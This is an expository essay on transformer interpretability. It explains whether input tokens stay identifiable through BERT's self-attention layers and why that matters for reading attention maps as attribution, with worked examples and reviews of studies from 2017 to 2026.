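# Whether tokens keep their identity through self-attention, and what this means for attribution by attention

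## What self-attention does to a token's vector

Self-attention is the operation that moves information between the words of a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. For every word, self-attention computes a set of weights over the words of the text. Researchers soon began to draw these weights as maps and read them as a record of which words a model had used. That reading is a form of attribution, because it assigns credit for a model's output to parts of its input.

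A transformer is a stack of layers, and only the first layer works on vectors that each stand for one word. Every later layer works on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. A large attention weight between two positions at layer eight therefore connects two mixtures, and we can use it to learn about the words at those positions only to the extent that each mixture can still be identified with its own word. Researchers disagree widely about that extent, partly because they mean different things by "token identity".

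### One layer, step by step

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's place in the sequence is its position, and each position has one vector at every layer. Most of the early work on token identity used BERT, a model from Google. The smaller of its two main versions has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Before the first layer, BERT turns each token into an input embedding, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself (out of a vocabulary of 30,000), one for its position, and one for which of two sentences it belongs to. BERT also adds an extra token, [CLS], at the start of every input. In tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review, the classifier uses the last vector at [CLS], so attribution usually concerns which tokens contributed to that vector.

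The token itself enters the computation only at the input embedding. This is still true of the standard design in 2026. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as looking up the token once and then permanently discarding its index. Any trace of a word at layer 12 must therefore have been carried there by the vectors.

Each layer starts with attention, which runs in several parallel heads (12 in the smaller BERT). A head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by one learned matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. It takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$, divides by the square root of the head's dimension (usually 64), and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. An attention map shows only these shares, which are called the attention weights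 $\alpha_{i,j}$.

The weights do not multiply the vectors $x_j$ directly. The head first sends each $x_j$ through a third matrix, $W_V$, to make a shorter value vector. After the weighting, an output projection $W_O$ brings the result back to full length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write what head $h$ delivers to position $i$ as

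$$\mathrm{ATTN}^{h}(x_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha^{h}_{i,j}\,f^{h}(x_j),\qquad f^{h}(x)=\left(xW^{h}_V+b^{h}_V\right)W^{h}_O .$$

In this formula, a position contributes its attention weight times its transformed vector $f(x_j)$, so the weight alone does not measure the contribution. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to a position whose transformed vector has length 1, and 20% to a position whose transformed vector has length 10. The first supplies a vector of length 0.8 and the second a vector of length 2. An attention map would highlight the position that contributes less, even in the first layer, before any mixing has happened.

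The outputs of all the heads add up. Then comes the residual connection, which adds the position's old vector $x_i$ back in, and then layer normalisation (LN). The attention block as a whole computes

$$\tilde{x}_i=\mathrm{LN}\Big(x_i+\sum_{h}\sum_{j}\alpha^{h}_{i,j}f^{h}(x_j)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{LN}(y)=\frac{y-m(y)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma+\beta .$$

Here $m(y)$ is the mean of the numbers in the vector $y$, $s(y)$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. Position $i$ can keep its own content by attending to itself, and the residual connection also adds its old vector to the heads' output, regardless of what the heads do. An attention map doesn't show the residual connection's contribution.

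Kobayashi and colleagues showed that this expression splits exactly into one vector per input position plus a constant. The attention part is already a sum, and the residual connection adds to the share of position $i$ itself. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the total and divides by its spread, $s(y)$. Since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, one can subtract each part's own mean and divide every part by the same $s(y)$.

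The split is "without approximation" only if the weights $\alpha$ and the divisor $s(y)$ are treated as fixed at their values for this input. Both depend on the tokens, so replacing token B with another word also changes the weights on A and C. The split attributes this influence of B to A and C.

Last comes the feed-forward layer, a small network that treats each position separately. In the version of Vaswani and colleagues it is

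$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2 ,$$

and in the smaller BERT it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinks them again. Another residual connection and another layer normalisation follow, which gives the layer's output: $\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{x}_i+\mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{x}_i))$. The feed-forward layer brings no new tokens into a position. It does reshape the mixture it finds there, and in a way that resists bookkeeping. Say that tokens A and B supply 3 and −2 to one number inside it. Together they make 1, and $\max(0,1)=1$. Taken separately they give 3 and 0, which do not add up to 1. For this reason Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, could derive no linear split by token for this step.

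BERT is an encoder, so every position attends to the whole text. In decoder models such as GPT, a position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the first position never receives information from any other token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that newer models consistently normalise the input of each block instead of its output, and that some, such as Llama 2, skip the centring step. The path along the residual connections then becomes a plain running sum that starts with the input embedding and adds the output of every attention and feed-forward step. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the initial embedding, which carries no context, from the running sum, which picks up information from other tokens through the attention layers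 below. So in a current model the original embedding is still a term of the deepest vector, though it is less obvious whether anything can still use it there.

### Attribution, gradients and saliency

Attribution to input tokens scores each token by how much it contributed to a result, which may be the model's prediction or a hidden vector (the vector at a position after one or more layers). An attribution method needs a way to measure that contribution, and the main alternative to attention weights is the gradient.

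A gradient is a list of derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes when each number in an input embedding changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied gradients to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's coefficient measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image its class score is approximately linear, with the gradient as its coefficients.

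Saliency, in the sense that matters for language models, is an importance score for an input token that comes from the gradient of the model's output. The simplest score is the length of the gradient vector for that token. A common alternative multiplies the gradient by the embedding first. With $y_c$ for the score of the correct class and $e_i$ for the input embedding, Modarressi and colleagues use

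$$\mathrm{Saliency}_i=\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial e_i}\odot e_i\right\rVert_2 .$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what it measures. If an output equals $5x$ and $x$ is 0.01, the gradient is 5 but gradient times input is only 0.05. The output is very sensitive to changes in $x$, even though $x$ has contributed very little to it. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, therefore reserve "sensitivity" for the plain gradient and "saliency" for the product. Much of the literature on token mixing uses "saliency" for both.

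Bastings and Filippova argue for using saliency scores, such as those based on gradients, instead of attention weights to find which input words mattered. Gradients cover the whole computation from the embeddings to the prediction, whereas an attention weight describes one step of it, on vectors that may already contain information from other words. I find this objection to raw attention weights hard to answer. But gradients describe the effect of small changes around the actual input, and for a well-fitted function they can be close to zero even where the input plainly matters.

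### Three tokens through two layers

The table shows the mixture each position holds after the first layer in a hypothetical text of three tokens, A, B and C. The last column gives the share that position A draws from each position in layer 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, all figures include what the residual connection carries forward.

| Position | Share of token A after layer 1 | Share of token B after layer 1 | Share of token C after layer 1 | What position A draws from it in layer 2 |
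|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% |

The layer-2 map for position A points to C, with 70%, and gives B the smallest weight of the three. But position C now holds mostly B. Token B reaches position A by three routes, through each of the three positions, and its share is the sum over the routes:

$$0.2\times0.3+0.1\times0.5+0.7\times0.6=0.06+0.05+0.42=0.53 .$$

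The same sum gives 21% for token A and 26% for token C. So the token with the smallest weight on the map contributed more than half of the result, twice as much as the token with the largest weight.

With two layers and three tokens, a reader could work this out by hand from the two maps. Across 12 layers, even a three-token text has 3<sup>11</sup>, or 177,147, routes from a given input token to a given final position, too many to trace by hand. Multiplying the layers' maps together as matrices adds up all the routes at once. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) named this procedure rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) write out the same sum for the [CLS] token over two layers in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*.

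The percentages are a simplification, and Abnar and Zuidema themselves warn that treating attention weights as proportions of information requires many simplifying assumptions. Unlike liquids in a mixture, vectors can cancel. If A supplies +5 along some direction and B supplies −4, the position ends up with 1, and there is no natural sense in which five-ninths of that 1 comes from A.

Partial cancellation happens in real models. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the running sum in GPT-2 Medium, a decoder model, into the token's own embedding and everything that context has added. The embedding keeps a length of about 3.1, while the context part grows from 6.3 near the bottom of the model to 9.7 near the top. The paper reports a cosine of about −0.35 between the two, so they point partly in opposite directions. If that cosine holds at the top layer, their sum has a length of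 about 9.1, so adding the embedding makes the vector shorter than the context part alone. A table of positive shares cannot show this reduction.

The example also ignores the feed-forward layer, for which no exact shares exist. A figure like 53% therefore depends on the rule chosen to calculate it, and another reasonable rule could give a different figure. Whichever rule is used, the position with the largest weight need not carry its own word.

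### Three senses of token identity

Three different relations between a hidden vector and the input token at its position go by the name of token identity.

Recovering a token means working out which token it was from its vector. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call a token identifiable if some function $g$ maps its hidden vector back to its input embedding. In practice, they train an approximation of $g$ and check whether the input embedding nearest to its output, among those in the same sentence, is the token's own.

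Contribution is the share of the vector that the token supplied, by whatever rule one has adopted for shares.

Resemblance means that the vector still lies close to the token's input embedding. Testing for it requires no training. Brunner and colleagues also do this as a baseline, by looking up the input embedding nearest to the raw hidden vector.

None of these implies another, as small examples show. Suppose a token's embedding is (3, 4) and a layer only rotates it by a quarter turn, to (−4, 3). The dot product of the two vectors is −12 + 12 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0 and they no longer resemble each other. But rotating the vector back recovers the original exactly, and the new vector still comes entirely from the token.

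A token can also be recoverable from a vector to which it contributed little. Suppose the token writes only to the vector's first number and its context writes only to the second, giving (1, 9). Measured by length, the token supplied a tenth. If different tokens write different first numbers, the first number still identifies the token without error. Brunner and colleagues found something like this in BERT, where the original token can often be recovered even though other tokens together, or even a single other token, contribute more. BERT's training provides a more extreme case. It replaces some tokens with a placeholder and has the model predict them from the rest of the text. When the prediction succeeds, the hidden word can be recovered from the vector at that position, even though it never entered the model there.

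A token can also supply all of its output vector and still become unidentifiable. Suppose two words have the embeddings (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and a layer sets the second number to zero. Both become (1, 0). Each result comes entirely from its own word and has a cosine above 0.99 with that word's embedding, but no function can tell from the result which word it was. Exact collisions like this are a toy case, because Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models send different texts to different hidden vectors. Near-collisions do occur, and Jaiswal and colleagues found them between words that appear in the same contexts, such as two different years.

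Contribution is the sense that matters for reading an attention map. If position A attends to position C, it follows that the model used word C only if word C supplied most of the vector at position C. Being able to recover the word from that vector, even perfectly, is not enough. In the vector (1, 9), the word can be recovered perfectly, but nine-tenths of what any later layer receives from that position is something else.

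## 2017 to 2019: attention maps read as relations between words

A tool for drawing attention maps came out with the transformer in 2017, and *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) extended it to BERT and GPT-2. Vig's version prints the text in two columns and draws a line from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it attends to, with heavier lines for larger weights. The user chooses the layer and the head, but both columns show the input words at every layer. A line at layer 10 therefore looks just like a line at layer 1, where each vector does stand for a single word.

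In one of Vig's examples, on gender bias, GPT-2 continued a text in which a doctor asks a nurse a question and the next sentence begins with "She" or "He". Its continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" the doctor. In a head that seemed to connect pronouns with the people they refer to, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig concluded that the model is "heavily influenced by its perception of gender associated with words".

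The continuations already support the claim of bias. The map suggests that one particular head may be a source of it, but that interpretation depends on tokens keeping their identity. "Doctor" comes before "nurse" in the text, so above the first layer the vector at "nurse" can contain a good deal of information from "doctor". Even with a heavy line from "She" to "nurse", the head may still have retrieved information about the doctor.

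Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured the accuracy of such readings. They called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight measures how much one word counts when the model computes the next vector for another. They treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a parser that needs no training, taking the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction for a given word. They checked these predictions against newspaper text annotated for grammar. Head 10 in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, whereas always guessing the word two places to the left gave 40.0%. Head 11 in the same layer linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7% for the best fixed guess. For coreference, the task of linking a mention of something to an earlier mention of it, a head in layer 5 reached 65%,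 close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system. No single head did well on grammar as a whole; the best got 34.5%, against 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

These accuracies measure which positions the heads attend to, so they hold regardless of what the vectors at those positions contain. Head 10 in layer 8 does attend to the position where the verb entered the model, but whether the vector there still represents the verb depends on how the seven layers below mixed information between positions.

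### Three uses of the assumption

Later in 2019, Brunner and colleagues explicitly raised this mixing as an objection, and researchers were still restating it in 2026. Brunner's group found three kinds of work that assumed, without testing it, that tokens keep their identity.

Most of their examples are attention maps with lines between words. They list twelve works here, including the original transformer paper, the BERT paper, and papers by Vig and by Clark and colleagues.

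Other work adds up the attention that one position receives over several layers or heads. Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, did this to work out what a pronoun refers to, because they took attention to establish "a relationship between words". An example is "The cup did not fit in the box because it was too wide", where "it" could refer to the cup or the box. *Does the Objective Matter?* (2020), which adapts the method, explains that it compares the weights the pronoun gives to the two candidates in every head of every layer, keeps the larger and sets the smaller to zero. The remaining weights are pooled into a score for each candidate, and the method picks the candidate with the higher score. But the position of "cup" holds a different mixture of words at each layer. If it holds mostly "cup" at layer 2 and mostly "box" at layer 11, the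 pooled score for "cup" counts attention to both words.

Brunner and colleagues also object to some uses of probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's hidden vectors to predict some property of the word at each position, such as its part of speech. Researchers usually take success to mean that the model still represents the word's property at that layer. But the probe's accuracy shows only that the property is available at the position, and the word there may not have supplied it. The probe could succeed even on a vector that had lost the information about its own word, since a preceding "the" already makes a noun likely.

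Summing over layers seems the riskiest of these practices, because it requires each position to represent the same word at every layer summed. A map of a single layer requires this only at that layer, and in the first layer it is automatically true.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Over the same months, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. At first they studied models much simpler than BERT. In most of them, a recurrent network reads the text word by word in both directions and produces one hidden vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier uses the average to make the prediction.

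Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. To test the first condition, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention and gradients correlated at 0.37 on average for IMDb film reviews, but at only about 0.1 for posts about baseball and hockey.

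For the second test they kept the hidden vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", with practically the same prediction. One exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes. Changing its attention weights did change its positive predictions, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

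Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and counted how many they had to remove before the model's decision changed. A good ranking of importance should change the decision after few removals. Removing the single largest weight usually left the decision unchanged. When they removed many weights, ranking them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight worked better than ranking them by size. For every model that mixed the words before attention, the number of texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention ranking did.

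Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without asking whether any trained model would produce them. And the existence of a second explanation, in their view, doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests of their own:

- They forced the weights to be equal. On two news datasets this hardly hurt performance, so they dropped those datasets from the argument: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
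- They trained eight models from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. For negative cases in the diabetes data they varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights found there less impressive.
- They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention weights far from the original ones. Such models do exist, but the weights usually could not move as far as in the search by Jain and Wallace.
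- They took the attention weights of a trained recurrent model and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word alone. On IMDb, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the imposed ones. (The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) With weights from the imitating models it scored only 0.700.

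They concluded that the answer depends on what one wants from an explanation. Attention can give a plausible account of a prediction, but the alternative weights should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon.

This dispute is mostly about the step from a position's vector to the prediction, and whether a vector that gets a large weight mattered to that prediction. Token identity concerns the earlier step, from the word to the vector. Either step can fail without the other. A head's weights could rank its input vectors perfectly by importance even if every vector were a mixture of ten words. Weights over unmixed word vectors can still mislead if the vectors differ greatly in length. Serrano and Smith deliberately separated the two steps by erasing vectors at the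 attention layer, rather than words from the text, to test attention apart from whatever the earlier layers had done.

In practice the two problems get entangled because, as Bastings and Filippova observe, the stated goal of the papers in the dispute is to find how responsible each input token is for a prediction, which requires both steps to work. Jain and Wallace suspected that the trouble came from computing attention over hidden vectors that any word may have influenced, and then displaying it over the original words. Their results fit this suspicion. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that handles each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on IMDb, and from about 0.1 to 0.65 on the sports posts. Serrano and Smith saw a similar change when there was no mixing before the attention layer. Decisions flipped after far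 fewer removals, and attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better.

The fourth test of Wiegreffe and Pinter, by contrast, gives some evidence for the word-by-word reading. The recurrent model had computed its attention weights from mixed vectors, yet the same weights helped a network that saw only the separate words. So in those models, a large weight on a position did tend to mark a useful word at that position. But the models had only one attention layer, and none of the three papers tested stacked self-attention.

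### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues showed mathematically that for long texts, the output of a transformer's attention head does not determine the head's attention weights.

For one position, let $\alpha=(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n)$ be the weights that a head gives to the $n$ positions of the text. Let $V$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the value vectors, each with 64 numbers, and let $T=VW_O$ contain the transformed vectors that the weights multiply. The head's output is $\alpha T$. Now add a change $\delta$ to the weights. The output stays the same exactly when

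$$(\alpha+\delta)\,T=\alpha T,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta T=0 .$$

The rank of $T$, the number of its linearly independent rows, determines how many such changes exist. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, and $V$ has only 64 columns, so the rank of $T$ is at most 64. The condition $\delta T=0$ therefore amounts to at most 64 independent equations. With 512 tokens, the longest input BERT accepts, $\delta$ has 512 unknowns, which leaves at least 512 − 64 = 448 independent directions in which the weights can change without altering the output.

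Attention weights must also be positive and add up to 1. To keep the sum at 1, the entries of $\delta$ must add up to 0, which is one more equation and leaves at least 447 directions. Requiring positive weights removes none of these directions. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any direction keeps every weight positive. Infinitely many sets of weights can therefore produce the same head output, and everything the model computes afterwards is the same too. For texts of up to 64 tokens, the weights are unique as long as the rows of $T$ are independent.

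A case with three tokens and a head dimension of 1 shows the effect. Let the transformed values be 1, 2 and 3.

| Weights on the three tokens | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 | 2 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 | 2 |

One of these maps gives the middle token no weight, one gives it all the weight, and one weights all three tokens equally. (A real softmax can only come very close to the zeros.) Any two of the maps differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1), whose entries add up to 0 and whose effect on the output is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0.

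A map correctly displays the particular set of weights the model computed. But the argument undermines the inference from a striking difference between two maps to a difference in what the heads did.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, replied that the proof ignores how the head computes its weights from queries and keys, which are also short. For a text of 100 tokens, the scores that enter the softmax form a 100 by 100 table. Since the head computes this table from queries and keys with 64 numbers each, the table's rank is at most 64, and many of the alternative weights in the proof would need a higher rank. They tested this on IMDb reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, constructing 1,000 alternatives per review by the method of Brunner and colleagues. Every alternative needed a higher rank than the head could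 produce.

This shows a gap in the proof, but it doesn't establish that the weights are unique. The alternatives were random combinations, and a random table nearly always has full rank, so the test could easily have missed rarer alternatives that do fit. Bhardwaj and colleagues still describe the weights as prone to be non-unique.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also proposed two changes to the design. Shorter keys restrict the possible weights further, and longer value vectors remove the surplus of unknowns. With value vectors of 512 numbers instead of 64, they found no output-preserving changes for texts of up to about 380 tokens. The changes did not reduce accuracy. On IMDb, the standard design scored 80.3% with keys of 64 numbers and 88.4% with keys of a single number, while the version with long value vectors scored 87.7% and 88.8%. But these were one-layer models trained from scratch to classify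 text, and the researchers suspect that harder tasks may need longer keys.

### Effective attention and the separator token

If part of the attention weights has no influence on the output, one can try to remove it. Brunner and colleagues split the weights into a part that $T$ sends to zero and a part at right angles to it. They call the second part effective attention:

$$\alpha=\alpha^{\parallel}+\alpha^{\perp},\qquad \alpha^{\parallel}T=0,\qquad \alpha T=\alpha^{\perp}T .$$

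In the three-token case, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention, (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which again gives 1/7 + 4/7 + 9/7 = 2. The entries add up to 6/7 rather than 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they can't be read as shares.

Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], a token that BERT's input format places at the end of each text segment. Their inputs mostly had 128 tokens, including two [SEP]s, so an even spread would have given the two together about 1/64. The [SEP] positions put more than 90% of their own attention on themselves and each other, so they gather little from the rest of the text that they could summarise for other positions. Clark and colleagues also computed how much the model's loss (its prediction error in training) would change with each attention weight, and from layer 5 on, the weights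 on [SEP] made almost no difference. They proposed that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Vig saw something similar in GPT-2, where many heads put all their attention on the first token.

When Brunner and colleagues plotted effective attention on the same Wikipedia data, the peak at [SEP] disappeared, as did a sharp peak at punctuation in layers 10 to 12. This agrees with the gradient result of Clark and colleagues and explains it, because most of the weight on [SEP] was in the part of attention that the transformed vectors cancel.

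Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison with BERT trained on each of five language tasks, using a classifier that sorts attention maps by shape. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, vertical stripes, which mostly come from many words attending to a separator, fell from 27.9% of maps to 11.5%. Block shapes, where words attend broadly within their own sentence, rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. In the last layer, the attention from [CLS] to [SEP] dropped on all tasks but one, and more of the attention from [CLS] went to nouns, pronouns and verbs.

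Sun and Marasović found that [CLS] kept its weight across the five tasks. Brunner and colleagues had seen the weight on both [CLS] and [SEP] vanish in a single example from layer 4, but had warned against generalising from it. Sun and Marasović note that a 2020 analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues, which measures the length of each weighted vector, found small contributions from both tokens. The two ways of correcting attention weights therefore give similar results for [SEP] but not for [CLS].

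Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention because it is by design the part that affects the output. In the three-token case with weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), however, effective attention gives the middle token 2/7, twice as much as the first, although the head takes nothing from that token. Effective attention depends only on the output and the transformed vectors, so it would be the same if the head had used the middle token to produce the same output. It is useful for spotting weight that doesn't affect the output, as at [SEP], but less reliable as a measure of what each position contributed.

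It also doesn't resolve the question of token identity. In their layer-4 example, a passage about the children of military families, Brunner and colleagues point to the largest effective weight away from the diagonal. It connects the verb "make" with a "them" 48 positions earlier, which refers to the same children as the verb's own object. They read this as a link that raw attention had hidden. But at layer 4 the weight again connects two vectors that each mix information from several tokens.

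## 2019: recovering the input word from a deep vector

Brunner and colleagues tested how well input tokens can be recovered from the hidden vectors at each of the 12 layers of the smaller pretrained BERT, without fine-tuning. With a simple learned map, they recovered the right token for 93% of the vectors in the last layer. How strong this evidence is depends on how many candidate tokens there were and what information the map could use.

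### The experiment

The texts came from MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs for training models to recognise paraphrases. Brunner and colleagues ran 408 pairs through BERT, each pair as a single input of 26 to 92 tokens, and kept the vectors at every position and layer. They had 21,723 tokens in all. (They give the average length as 58 tokens, although 21,723 divided by 408 is 53.)

Let $e_i$ be the input embedding at position $i$, and $h_i^{l}$ the hidden vector there after layer $l$. For each layer, they trained a map $\hat g_l$ to turn $h_i^{l}$ into something as close as possible to $e_i$. A token counts as identified if its own embedding is the nearest neighbour (NN) of the result within the same sentence pair:

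$$\mathrm{NN}\big(\hat g_l(h_i^{l})\big)=e_i .$$

The identifiability rate is the percentage of tokens for which this holds. Random guessing would give a rate of about 1 in 58, or 1.7%. A low rate would not prove that the information was lost, because a better map might recover it.

They tried a linear map, which multiplies the vector by a 768 by 768 matrix, and a small network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They trained each once with the straight-line distance between vectors (L2) and once with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. The baseline was the same lookup on the raw hidden vector.

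The experiment used ten-fold cross-validation. Each fold used 70% of the data for training, 15% for deciding when to stop training and 15% for testing, and no sentence was split between the parts. The maps were therefore not trained on any of the test sentences, though the training sentences would have contained many of the same words.

### Results by layer

The untrained lookup worked well up to layer 4, but after that its rate fell roughly in a straight line. The trained maps' rates fell much less. The linear map with cosine distance achieved the 93% at the last layer, and Brunner and colleagues report that the non-linear map did almost as well with that distance.

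In the deeper layers, many vectors are no longer closest to their own input embedding, but multiplying them by one matrix, the same for every token, makes most of them closest to it again. Much of the apparent loss of token identity is therefore a change in how the vectors encode the token.

Some of the loss in raw resemblance may also come from a few extreme coordinates. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that coordinate 557 holds the smallest value in 96.6% of BERT's hidden vectors. When they set such coordinates to zero, a word's vectors in different sentences became more similar, so raw comparisons can overstate how much context has changed a vector. A learned matrix can remove the effect of such coordinates. But the extreme values are present from the first layer on, and the untrained lookup still works there,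 so they can't fully explain the lookup's decline after layer 4.

Maps trained on one layer transferred better to earlier layers than to later ones. The recovery rate of the linear map trained on layer 1 fell below 70% at layers 11 and 12. The map trained on layer 12 scored 94% on that layer, and its rate rose almost steadily towards the earlier layers. A map trained on layer 6 also did well on earlier layers and badly on later ones. This may be because later layers add context along directions that are still unused at layer 1. Training on layer 12 would fit a map to ignore those directions, with little loss of accuracy on earlier layers, whereas training on layer 1 would not.

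Layer 12 seems to be a special case, because even the map from layer 11 did suddenly worse on it. Brunner and colleagues suspect that BERT's second training task is the cause. In that task, BERT judges whether one sentence follows another, directly using only the last-layer vector at [CLS].

The results were similar on two other datasets. CoLA consists of single sentences that average 11 tokens, so guessing scores 9%. MNLI consists of sentence pairs that may entail or contradict each other. The experiment used 500 MNLI examples with 19,839 tokens in total, and guessing scores 2.6% on them.

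### Why direction matters more than length

Cosine distance recovered more tokens than L2 distance, and Brunner and colleagues conjecture from this that BERT keeps most of the identity information in the angle of its vectors. Suppose one token's input embedding is (3, 4), another's is (5, 9), and a layer doubles the first to (6, 8). The doubled vector lies at distance 5 from its own embedding and only 1.4 from the other, so an L2 lookup picks the wrong token. Its angle hasn't changed, so a cosine lookup picks the right one. A linear map can undo a doubling of every vector, but not a stretch that differs from vector to vector.

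Other results in the appendix fit the conjecture. With L2 distance, the non-linear map reached 82% at layer 11 and 80% when trained on four-fifths of the data, so a shortage of data probably wasn't what limited it. Brunner and colleagues also tried to match each vector to the one a layer below, without a map. Both distances worked well, so each layer makes only small changes, but cosine worked better. Fine-tuning BERT on MRPC or CoLA made L2 matching across the last layer much worse but hardly affected cosine matching.

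Layer normalisation may explain this. It gives every vector the same length before applying its learned weights and offsets, so length is poorly suited to storing information about a word.

### Few candidates, and positions in the target

The lookup chooses among about 58 tokens, which takes about 6 bits of information, while choosing from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 would take about 15. A vector could therefore pass the test after losing most of the information about its word. For instance, knowing that the word was a past-tense verb might leave only two or three candidates in the pair.

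Another problem is that the target, the input embedding $e_i$, includes a position vector. No two candidates share a position, so a map could in principle score 100% by recovering the position and nothing about the word.

The repeated words in MRPC suggest that the maps used something besides the word. Brunner and colleagues print one sentence pair, about a company's pie business, in which 31 of the 42 tokens occur more than once. A map that recovered every word but had to guess between copies would get 26 of the 42 tokens right on average, or 62%. If this pair is typical, a map could not reach 93% using the word alone.

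The extra information could be less specific than the exact position. In the same pair, knowing the word and which sentence it is in would identify every token except the two copies of "the" in the first sentence, and guessing between those would give 41 out of 42 on average. BERT's vectors do carry this information. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) found in *What do you mean, BERT?* that the sentence a word occurs in leaves "a noticeable trace" on its vector.

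### Does BERT forget positions?

In response to the worry about positions, Brunner and colleagues cite *Open Sesame* (Lin, Tan and Frank, 2019), which found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. They argue that BERT does not rely only on position to keep track of tokens, since tokens remain identifiable beyond that layer.

Lin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer to pick out the $n$th token of a newspaper sentence, for $n$ from 2 to 9. In layers 1 to 3 it was almost always right. From layer 4 on, its accuracy fell sharply as $n$ grew. Luo and colleagues later trained a linear classifier to predict a token's exact position in film-review sentences. Its accuracy was also nearly perfect in the lowest three layers and declined gradually above them.

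Position does fade, but that isn't a full answer. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, every layer still did better than input embeddings with the position part removed. Both tests also required the exact position, while the lookup can work with a rough one. If a vector shows only that its token is near the 30th place, that may leave ten candidates, and a rough idea of the word can be enough to pick the right one. Lin and colleagues also tested only up to the ninth token, in sentences of at most 30, while the MRPC inputs run to 92.

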